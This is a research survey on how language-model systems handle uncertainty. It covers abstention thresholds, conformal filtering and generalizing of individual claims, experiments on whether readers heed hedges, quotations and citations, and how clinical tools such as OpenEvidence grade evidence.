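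Training a model to judge its own ability can also damage its other skills. Yang and colleagues trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger model. Models trained only on that decision kept, on average, 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. Reinforcement learning preserved essentially all of it. Using a separate probe also preserved performance, but its judgments were less accurate.

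Training and thresholds can work together. Luo and colleagues train a model to state its confidence so that right answers rank above wrong ones. The model receives a reward for each right answer and a penalty for each wrong one, and both are larger when the answer's confidence ranks higher within its batch. The developer still sets the threshold outside the model.

### Do models respond to the cost of an error?

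It would be simpler to state the stakes in the prompt and let the model choose whether to answer. Wang and colleagues tested this in January 2026 by telling models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. If the penalty is λ, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

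The models hardly changed their behavior as the penalty rose. They kept answering nearly all the hard questions, even when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The newest model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025, so later models may behave differently.

The researchers then made the decision for the models by applying the formula to each model's stated confidence. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, adjusted for the size of the penalty.

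| Model | Model decides | Formula decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The formula helped all ten models, but they all still scored below 0, the score for never answering. Their confidence was so inflated that wrong answers still passed the threshold. Applying Chow's rule in ordinary code fixes the decision about whether to answer, but the developer also has to correct the confidence scores against graded answers.

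Training can run into a related problem. Terven and colleagues rewarded a model according to the stated penalty and found that a much stricter threshold lowered its coverage by only 2 points. They note that this may be because their method compares each sampled response with the others for the same question. If none of the samples is an abstention, a higher penalty lowers all the rewards by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change and the model gets no signal that errors now carry a larger penalty.

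## Can a system weaken or drop single claims instead of the whole answer?

Someone who asks whether magnesium helps with muscle cramps, without mentioning age or pregnancy, needs an answer that covers several groups. The trials agree for older adults and conflict for pregnancy, and there are none for exercise. If the system states the whole answer equally firmly, it will be too weak for older adults or too strong for the other groups. The system can avoid this by deciding how firmly to state each claim, as the table shows with an invented draft.

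| Claim in the draft | Evidence | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium is unlikely to help older adults | The trials agree | Keep | No change |
| Older adults have 0.18 fewer cramps a week | The plausible range runs from 0.84 fewer to 0.49 more | Generalize | Any average effect is probably smaller than one cramp a week |
| Magnesium relieves cramps in pregnancy | The trials conflict | Hedge | It is unclear whether magnesium helps in pregnancy, because small trials disagree |
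| Magnesium works after 60 days | One review for family doctors gives this weak support | Quote | "limited evidence that magnesium oxide may improve nocturnal leg cramps after 60 days" |
| Magnesium relieves cramps during exercise | No randomized trials | Delete | Nothing, or a note that no trials exist |

A single decision about the whole answer works less well as the answer gets longer. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, found that biographies by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 contained about 50 claims on average. If each claim had a 98% chance of being right and errors were independent, only 36% of 50-claim biographies would be free of error. A system that required 90% confidence in the whole text would withhold such a biography, even though 49 of its 50 claims would be right on average.

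### Splitting and scoring

The system first writes a draft. A language model then splits the draft into atomic claims, which are short statements that each express one piece of information and make sense alone. For example, "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" contains a nationality, a profession and a date, and the model may assign high confidence to the first two but not the third.

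A second step scores each claim. The system can ask the model how confident it is in the claim, or generate several more answers and count how many repeat it. If the system has retrieved documents, it can check the claim against them with an entailment model, a program trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these scorers on biographies. An entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat language models that rated the claims, while using less than a hundredth of the computation. Among the language models, numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no ones, and averaging several ratings helped, but larger models were not reliably better.

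A confidence measure that works on one kind of text may not work on another. P(True) ranked short factual answers fairly well in the tests of whole-answer thresholds, but it did worse than chance when Goren and colleagues used it on claims in biographies. It scored a correct claim above an incorrect one 35% of the time, compared with 74% for stated confidence.

### Deleting claims with a guarantee

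Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose a cutoff for deleting claims. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set limits on future ones. The developer picks an acceptable error rate α and then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect *n* calibration questions like those the system will face, and have the system answer them.
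2. Split each answer into claims, score the claims, and have people check them against a trusted reference.
3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim, or 0 if it has none. Deleting everything at or below this score would have removed every error.
4. Sort the *n* recorded scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cutoff. The brackets mean rounding up.
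5. In each new answer, delete the claims that score at or below the cutoff, and have a model join the rest into readable text.

Suppose there are nine calibration answers, with recorded scores of 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For an error rate of 20%, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.70. A new answer about a town library contains four claims:

| Claim | Score | At a cutoff of 0.70 |
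|---|---|---|
| The library is on Market Street | 0.95 | Keep |
| It holds the town archive | 0.85 | Keep |
| It opened in 1984 | 0.65 | Delete |
| A local architect designed it | 0.40 | Delete |

With an error rate of 10%, the cutoff rises to 0.90 and the system keeps only the address. With 5%, *k* is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the system has to delete every claim. To keep any claims at a 5% error rate, it needs at least 19 calibration answers.

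The method works because the new answer also has a highest-scoring wrong claim, although nobody knows which claim it is. If only chance decides which questions end up in the calibration set, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the ten scores. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being in the lowest eight, in which case the cutoff removes it and every other error. In general,

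P(the reference supports every claim that remains) ≥ 1 − α

As with the thresholds for whole answers, this probability is an average over similar questions and possible calibration sets. It does not mean that the library answer has an 80% chance of being free of error. A particular calibration set can also lead to a success rate below the target. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, the success rate varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

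In tests of the method, GPT-4 answered from memory. Before filtering, only about a quarter of its biographies were free of false claims. Deleting about half the claims raised this to about 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his birth date and a statement that he had been nominated three times for a literary award. It kept his newspaper career, his books and his teaching, so the biography was still useful.

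### When little or nothing remains

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* shows how much this matters when a small model answers from retrieved documents. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives these results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts:

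| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Kept claims with support | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 90.3% | 76.6% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 41.3% | 91.0% | 85.2% |
| 95% | 21.0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 88.5% |

At the 95% target, about 79 of every 100 answers are empty, 19 contain only supported claims, and 2 contain an unsupported one. The system meets its target, but about one in nine of the non-empty answers has an unsupported claim. The remaining claims are also no more reliable than those at the 80% target. A developer should therefore report how often answers are non-empty and how often those answers contain errors, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

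If the filter removes every claim, the system can fall back on excerpts or links. It could also search again, but filtering usually happens too late for that. Even in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), where a model decides whether to run a follow-up search, filtering starts only after the search ends and the model writes its answer.

Like the guarantee for whole answers, this one fails when new answers differ from the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the share but left many more answers empty, because the scores did not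 separate false claims from true ones and the only safe cutoff removed both.

### Making a claim less specific

If a system has fairly high confidence in the decade but not the year, it can change "It opened in 1984" to "It opened in the 1980s". Deleting the sentence would discard the decade too.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, tested this idea on short answers. When they asked ChatGPT for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils, it gave March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right. Their method, DRAG, samples several answers and asks a model for the most specific statement consistent with all of them, here "1958".

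To measure the benefit, the researchers gave each of 12,452 questions a list of correct answers from specific to general, such as Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer that matches any of them counts as accurate. A separate informativeness score is 1 for the most specific answer and falls by a constant factor with each more general level.

Google's PaLM 2-M gave wrong answers to 50% of these questions when it answered normally. Both DRAG and an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure reduced this to between 35% and 37%. The model declined about 20% of the questions with the instruction but only 7% with DRAG, which also led it to give correct but less specific answers to about 20%.

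A system can instead keep the specific claim and mark its doubt, as in "It probably opened in 1984". Linguistic calibration means adjusting such phrases so that they match how often the claims are right. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, point out that readers may not know what probability "likely" stands for. Even "I think there is an 80% chance" might describe the model's feeling of certainty rather than its record of accuracy. A program that uses the text also has to decide what to do with a doubtful statement. They therefore express doubt by making the claim itself broader:

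1. Ask the model the same question 100 times and group answers with the same meaning.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the others one by one, closest in meaning first. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, the set takes in 2019 before 2016.
3. At each stage, have a model write one claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the rest.
4. Use held-out questions to find how many of the 100 answers a claim must cover to reach the desired accuracy.

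Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range on two question sets, one of them very hard. Telling the model to be less specific worked poorly, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" regardless of its uncertainty. On the hard set, the method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above GPT-4o's 38.2%. However, GPT-4o's score came from stricter grading that counted vaguer answers as wrong, so the comparison does not show that the smaller model contained more knowledge.

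Goren and colleagues extended the idea to long answers. For each doubtful claim, the model writes less and less specific versions and rates its confidence in each. The system keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or deletes the claim if none qualifies. In the library example, "opened in the 1980s" might score 0.88 and pass a threshold of 0.70.

In tests on five models, generalizing claims instead of deleting them reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve, where smaller is better, by an average of 20.7% for biographies and 13.2% for questions on other subjects. Risk is the share of claims without support in Wikipedia, and coverage is the share of the original information that remains. The largest reduction, 35.6%, was for GPT-5.2's biographies.

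The relative improvement can hide a high error rate. In a small test with ten biographies, 80.9% of the open model gpt-oss-120b's claims lacked support. Requiring a stated confidence of 80% reduced that share only to 64.2%, while keeping 75.8% of the information. Some of the unsupported claims may be true but missing from Wikipedia. Even so, the model's stated confidence was far too high, and a developer would have to use checked examples to set the threshold.

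All these experiments on generalizing used models that answered from memory. When a system answers from documents, the text often shows how specific the claim can be. If a page about lovastatin mentions only hyperlipidemia, as in the coarse-evidence tests described earlier, the system should name that broad family and nothing more specific.

### Showing evidence on both sides

Generalizing doesn't help much when two sources contradict each other. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a method that returns supporting and refuting passages for each claim. In one example, the claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by February 10, 2020. The method puts a version of a Wikipedia paragraph that gave 40,625 cases in the supporting set and another version that gave 40,627 in the refuting set.

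An entailment model estimates the probability that each passage supports the claim and the probability that the passage contradicts it. The developer sets a cutoff for each probability using claims whose passages people have already labeled. For a 90% target, the support cutoff must be low enough that 90% of the labeled claims with a supporting passage have at least one such passage scoring above the cutoff. The developer sets the contradiction cutoff the same way.

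If only one set contains passages, the system then rules for that side. If both do, it rules for the side with the higher-scoring passage, unless the gap between the scores is within a margin the developer sets. In that case, or if both sets are empty, the system abstains.

The guarantee covers only the passages, not the verdict. If the search found a truly supporting passage, the supporting set has at least a 90% chance of including one, again averaged over similar claims. The same holds for refuting passages. If the search found both kinds, the chance that both sets include a correct passage is at least 80%.

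On 2,000 test claims, the supporting sets met this standard for 92.1% of claims and the refuting sets for 92.9%. The supporting sets held 3.26 passages on average, of which fewer than half actually supported the claim. On a second collection, FEVER, the figures were only 83.3% and 81.5%, even though the researchers had recalibrated the method on that collection. Its verdicts there were right 80.2% of the time, about the same as the 80.5% for trusting the single highest-scoring passage. The method therefore helps readers by showing them the opposing evidence, since its verdicts are no better.

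A weak scorer harms the verdicts much more than it harms the evidence sets. When a weaker entailment model did the scoring, the evidence sets doubled in size but still met the standard for 87.7% of claims, while the accuracy of the verdicts fell from 89.8% to 51.6%.

Jenkins and Cardei found a more serious problem in a small trial of a complete system. They had a model answer 60 questions from retrieved passages and split the answers into 194 claims. The search had found no evidence either way for 142 of these, but the system never abstained on them, as it should have. Most of the 194 claims were remarks about missing context, which are unlike anything in the calibration data. The support cutoff was also very low, because to meet the 90% target on the original test data, the method had to accept passages that the scorer gave only about an 8% probability of supporting the claim. On FEVER,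 where the cutoff was about 60%, the method abstained on 72.8% of the claims that lacked evidence. A developer who wants dependable abstention should first check whether the retrieved text bears on the claim, for instance with a test for sufficient context.

### Claims that depend on one another

In many answers, some claims depend on others, so editing each claim separately can break the argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir et al., 2025) gives an example from algebra, in which a solution calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the results equal. The ordinary claim-by-claim filter deleted the second calculation but kept the step that used it, so readers could no longer follow the reasoning.

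To fix this, they have a model map which claims depend on which. The system may keep a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on, and they calibrate the cutoff on these linked groups. On competition mathematics, 90% of the filtered solutions were correct and coherent, and the filtering kept nearly 80% of the original claims.

Claims in biographies depend on each other much less. Rubin-Toles and colleagues could not draw sensible maps of these dependencies. Goren and colleagues found 114 dependencies among 619 claims in ten biographies, and generalizing or deleting claims left the meaning of a dependent claim unclear in only four cases. Medical advice probably falls in between, because a recommended dose may depend on a warning about kidney disease. If the warning scores lower than the dose, a simple filter could delete the warning and keep the dose.

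### Misleading omissions and useless claims

Deleting claims can mislead readers even if every remaining claim is true. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4's original answer listed four people named John Estes and included a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only a blues singer. A reader who meant someone else would not learn that the name was ambiguous. Similarly, a filter could remove a negative trial of magnesium in pregnancy and leave a positive one.

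The guarantee does not prevent this, because it covers only the claims that remain. Chen and colleagues measure whether a filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. That measure would catch a missing conclusion, but not necessarily a missing objection. A system can reduce the danger by noting where it removed a claim, and by hedging claims that oppose its conclusion rather than deleting them. Goren and colleagues also recommend telling readers when the system has made a claim less specific.

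Generalizing a claim keeps more of the answer than dropping it, but the result can be useless. At a high confidence setting, the rewriter built by Jiang and colleagues turned a man's birth date into "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". In tests by Goren and colleagues, a model originally suggested that a friend who had stopped replying might be upset, overwhelmed or busy. At a stricter setting, it wrote that the friend "may be experiencing an emotion".

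Vaguer claims are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues note that a model might guess from a Russian-sounding name that someone was born in Russia. The answer could be right even if the model has no other information about the person.

To detect vague claims, Goren and colleagues measure how far each one narrows the possibilities:

information = 1 − ln(number of things that fit the claim) / ln(number of things of that type)

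The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28 and "is a person" 0. The counts are rough, and the scores came within 0.05 of a human annotator's for only half of the claims checked. The formula also doesn't account for what the reader needs. Someone choosing a medicine may need the exact dose, and "a small dose" would not be enough, no matter how much it narrows the possibilities.

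Readers may still accept some loss of detail. Goren and colleagues found that people and language models usually preferred the generalized answers to the originals, though the strength of that preference depended on the model that wrote them. A developer can also set a minimum level of detail for each kind of claim and have the system quote the source when it cannot support that level in its own words.

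## Do readers heed hedges, quotations and links?

Hedging a claim or replacing it with a quotation protects readers only if it changes what they believe or do. In experiments, readers respond to plainly worded doubt, though often too little. Outside experiments, very few readers open the sources.

### Doubt in medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) recorded people's final answers as well as their opinions of the system. They gave 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies with links, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. These replies were wrong on four of the eight questions. In two of these three groups, a random half of the replies began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal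 ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Did their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", raised accuracy by almost nine points. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear", produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that first-person hedges work better.

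The hedges were placed at random, so they appeared on both right and wrong replies. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong reply raised the share of correct final answers from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right reply lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. Impersonal hedges had larger effects, raising the share from 32.8% to 48.0% on wrong replies and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% on right ones. Even with a hedge, people who saw a wrong reply did worse than people with no AI, who got 64.7% of the same questions right.

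These figures allow a rough check on the earlier payoff example, in which a wrong hedged summary lost 12 points and a wrong fluent answer lost 30. In the group that never saw a hedge, only 33.0% of final answers were correct when the AI's reply was wrong, 31.7 points below the group without AI. The loss was 12.7 points with a first-person hedge and 16.7 with an impersonal one. The ratio of the first-person loss to the unhedged loss is close to the ratio in the example, but the breakdown by right and wrong replies was exploratory, so the match may be partly luck.

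First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges), while impersonal hedges did not. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer impersonal hedges. In its design guidance, Microsoft gives first-person hedges as an example of good practice, but warns that such measures can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

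### Wording and length

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty" and "fairly" may be noise, though the gap between the extremes is not.

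The 4% seems to conflict with the medical experiment, where people agreed with more than 70% of the hedged replies. But people can agree with a reply without relying on it. There were only two possible answers, and people without AI reached the system's answer 58% of the time. The medical replies also followed the hedge with supporting text and links, which may have restored some of the confidence lost to the hedge.

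*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that extra text does have this effect. The researchers asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, judging only from its explanation. They scored the estimates by how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The internal probabilities of the three models scored 75–78%, while readers of their ordinary explanations scored 59–60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not fully convey to readers.

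The researchers then varied both the stated confidence and the length. Readers believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with a hedge. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare answer. Following "I'm not sure" with a long argument for the conclusion may therefore weaken the warning, and the extra words are better used to explain the reason for the doubt.

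Steyvers and colleagues also selected the cases in which the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

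These participants had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation, whereas Kim and colleagues let people look things up. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of questions on which people did their own web search from 23.0% to 34.1%. Being able to look things up probably explains why hedges improved decisions in one experiment and not in the other. Readers learn from a hedge that an answer may be wrong, but not what the right answer is, so a hedged summary should come with something to consult.

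### Hedges in the wrong place

Readers who heed hedges depend on the system to hedge the right claims. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* with a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which piece to place and the AI reports what it has done. They showed 210 people recordings of games in which GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece 36% of the time, and asked them whether they would accept each move.

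| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, plus hedges the researchers put on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, plus hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and the board itself | 64.8% | 30.1% |

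With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Well-placed hedges more than halved their acceptance of wrong moves, but the researchers could place them well only because they knew which moves were wrong. The model's own uncertainty predicted errors on these moves no better than chance. Compared with the description alone, hedges based on that uncertainty reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about 7 points and of right moves by more than 18.

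Kim and colleagues also placed their hedges at random, but the hedges did more good than harm, again probably because participants could check the answers. Some people who doubted a medical answer turned to a search engine, while people who doubted a puzzle move could do little except reject it or ask the AI about it. Where readers have no practical way to check, a developer should test the confidence estimator before adding hedges, because careful readers will heed misplaced ones.

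The plain description gave people a fact to compare with the instruction, without needing an estimate of confidence. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. Quoted evidence might help readers in the same way, although judging a recorded puzzle move is very different from reading a medical source.

### Labels and percentages

A system can also show its confidence outside the text. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest of these experiments, which found very small effects. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one screenshot of a chatbot's reply about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some replies were wrong. Most carried a cue of high or low confidence, which was a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources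 agreed.

People rated the accuracy of replies with high-confidence cues at 3.77 out of 5 and of those with low-confidence cues at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong replies differed by about as much, even though the wrong labetalol reply gave a starting dose five times too high. People were slightly more skeptical of the medical replies, but the cues had no more effect on how people rated those. The participants had no decision to make, which may have weakened the effect, and ratings of a screenshot are a poor guide to what a patient would do.

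Another reason may be that people disagree about what the cue means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and found that some took a percentage to mean the chance that the reply was right, others the share of the reply that was right, and others how closely the reply matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it. A sentence that gives the reason for the doubt, such as "two small trials disagree", is harder to misread in these ways than "60% confident".

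### Do people open the sources?

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said that they never verified a chatbot's answers, and the most common methods were searching online and reviewing the sources provided. But *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used records of actual browsing, found that users clicked on a cited source in just 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google often places above its results. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

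Those figures are observational, and the questions that trigger summaries may need fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomized field experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer to install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For one group, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of people in this group and the control group noticed no change or were unsure.

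| Searches that triggered a summary | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, not counting ads | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |

The summaries reduced clicks by 38% and increased searches without a click by 33%. Agarwal and Sen later revised these figures to 39.8% and 34.5%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that did not trigger a summary, as we would expect if the summaries caused the difference. Only summaries at the top of the page had an effect, though Google may place summaries lower down for different kinds of question.

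People with and without summaries were equally satisfied with their searches and rated the information equally good and equally easy to find. The experiment did not measure which group ended up better informed. Fewer clicks could mean that the summary answered the question correctly, or that the reader accepted a mistake without checking.

Readers who don't open citations can miss claims that the cited pages don't support. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 claims from Google's AI summaries against the cited pages and found 11.0% unsupported. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. The other unsupported claims did not appear in the text that the researchers' software could retrieve.

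People check much more when a researcher has given them a task. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could question the chatbot, open its links or consult other pages, and only 13% did none of these. In the medical experiment, people clicked on a link for about a third of the replies, but said they had based their answer on the linked sources about twice as often. Some may have counted reading the titles; one participant assumed that the AI was right if a link's title gave the same answer. Such experiments and people's own reports probably overstate how much a citation protects readers in ordinary use.

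A citation can reassure readers who never open it. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and others in which adding sources made people more confident in their answers and seemed to make the AI's replies more credible. Checking the sources helped people decide when to rely on the replies, but they still relied on some that were wrong.

### Are people safer with search results?

A page of links works only if people read the linked pages. Replacing a summary with links makes people more likely to read a source, but in the field experiment, people who saw no summary still finished 54% of the affected searches without opening an outside page. They may have found what they needed in the snippets under the links, or they may have given up.

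In the medical experiment, almost everyone in the group without AI searched the web, but the group still missed about a quarter of the questions. On the four questions that the AI answered correctly, this group was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 88.5% for people who saw the AI's replies without hedges. On the four that the AI answered incorrectly, the group without AI was right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw the unhedged replies.

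Which group does better therefore depends on how often the system is right. If *p* is the share of questions it answers correctly and readers otherwise behave as they did in the experiment, unhedged replies beat searching when

88.5*p* + 33.0(1 − *p*) > 77.9*p* + 64.7(1 − *p*)

which means *p* > 0.75. Doing the same with the figures for the first-person group lowers the threshold to about 0.57. So if a system is right 65% of the time on some type of question, readers would do better to search for themselves than to read its fluent answers, but better still with answers that sometimes carry a hedge.

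These thresholds are rough. Readers would probably trust a more accurate system more, so each of its errors would mislead more of them. Kim and colleagues used factual questions, which they chose because a search engine did not answer them directly, and deciding what to do about one's own symptoms is a different task. The AI replies date from July 2023, and current models would probably get more of the questions right. That would make fluent answers safer on average, but the decision to step down is about the questions a system is still likely to get wrong.

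### Putting the evidence in front of the reader

Quoted excerpts show part of the source in the answer itself, so readers can see it even if they don't open the link. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check and showed which part of the answer came from the source. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people engaged more with evidence when they could expand it inside the answer.

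There is less evidence about what readers then do. Quotations are quicker to verify than paraphrases, but none of the experiments described here compared the decisions of readers given quotations with those of readers given a summary of the same sources. The puzzle experiment suggests both a benefit and a risk, because people who could see the board accepted far fewer wrong moves but also rejected more right ones.

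### Laypeople and professionals

For members of the public, the best-supported design states doubt plainly at the start of the answer and keeps the evidence close enough to check. Confidence labels and links that readers must open have much weaker effects. In the field experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks more among people over 37 and among people comfortable with AI tools, so comfort with AI doesn't indicate that a reader will check. The effect was similar for men and women.

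The main experiments on hedging recruited crowdworkers or members of survey panels and did not compare them with professionals. Expertise could change the results in either direction. Steyvers and colleagues' participants gained nothing from overruling the model because they did not know the subject, whereas a pharmacist who sees doubt about a dose may know the right one or where to find it. But a confident, hurried pharmacist may skip the hedge. The developer of a tool for doctors or lawyers therefore cannot assume that the tool's users will show the nine-point gain from the medical experiment, and has to measure the effect on them.

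## How do medical tools decide how much to say?

Several AI tools now answer clinicians' questions, but in different forms. OpenEvidence is a search engine and chatbot that is free for American clinicians because it carries advertising. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* reported 915,000 verified American users in July 2026, more than 690,000 of them physicians. UpToDate, an older reference work from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, draws on more than 7,600 clinical experts. Its two AI products are Expert AI, which writes answers, and AI-enhanced search, which copies passages. The table compares these tools with VerifAI, a research system.

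| Tool | Usual form | When evidence is thin | When evidence is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | Prose with linked references | Adds a low letter grade; no published rule for changing the wording | Gives the letter U if it cannot assign a grade |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Prose with linked sources and stated assumptions | No published rule; depends on what UpToDate's editors wrote | Should not respond |
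| UpToDate AI-enhanced search | Quoted excerpts and ordinary search results | Same form | Ordinary search results remain available |
| VerifAI | Prose with citations | Colors each sentence by how well its source supports it | May state that no abstract is relevant |

Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI and EBSCO's Dyna AI attract much less public interest than OpenEvidence, which accounted for 98.7% of internet searches for leading tools of this kind up to June 2025, according to *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool*. *Best Evidence-Graded Medical AI Tools*, a comparison by a smaller competitor, iatroX, says that DynaMed, the reference work behind Dyna AI, has long had its own system for grading evidence. It also describes Vera Health as grading the evidence before writing an answer. iatroX's own tool favors stronger types of study when it searches, but the company does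 not claim that it grades the evidence for each answer. None of these descriptions gives a threshold of evidence quality below which a tool writes less.

### OpenEvidence's letter grades

OpenEvidence (2026) introduced a feature called EvidenceGrade in July, based on the GRADE procedure that medical reviewers use. The system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores the retrieved papers and weighs the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply to the question. Fierce Healthcare gives the meaning of each letter:

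- **A:** the best study designs achievable for the question, such as randomized trials, or current guidelines with strong recommendations.
- **B:** suitable designs with notable limitations, such as small samples.
- **C:** weaker designs, such as expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations.
- **D:** case reports, preclinical studies or reasoning from biological mechanisms.
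- **U:** no grade possible.

A letter grade is quick to read but, like GRADE's standard wording, omits the reason for the doubt. Magnesium for leg cramps in pregnancy might get a C because the trials conflict, and a treatment for which the only evidence is expert opinion could also get a C.

The grade can also be misleadingly high. Guideline panels sometimes make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, for example when a treatment might prevent death. Such a guideline could help an answer earn an A. A single letter for the whole answer also hides differences in the strength of evidence for each outcome, which GRADE rates separately.

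According to iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, OpenEvidence has acknowledged several other limits. The search may miss studies, especially negative ones. The system may also mistake several papers on the same patients for independent evidence, or count a trial twice if the answer cites both the trial and a meta-analysis that includes it. This is a competitor's summary, but any system that grades only what its search returns would face these problems.

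In its announcement, OpenEvidence doesn't mention changing the answer to match the letter, so a doctor could see a confidently worded paragraph with a D beside it. In the experiments on confidence labels, the labels barely changed how accurate people thought a reply was. OpenEvidence could instead use the letter to choose the form of the answer, with fluent answers for A, hedged summaries for B, excerpts for C, and links for D or U. It would first need to check how often answers with each letter are right.

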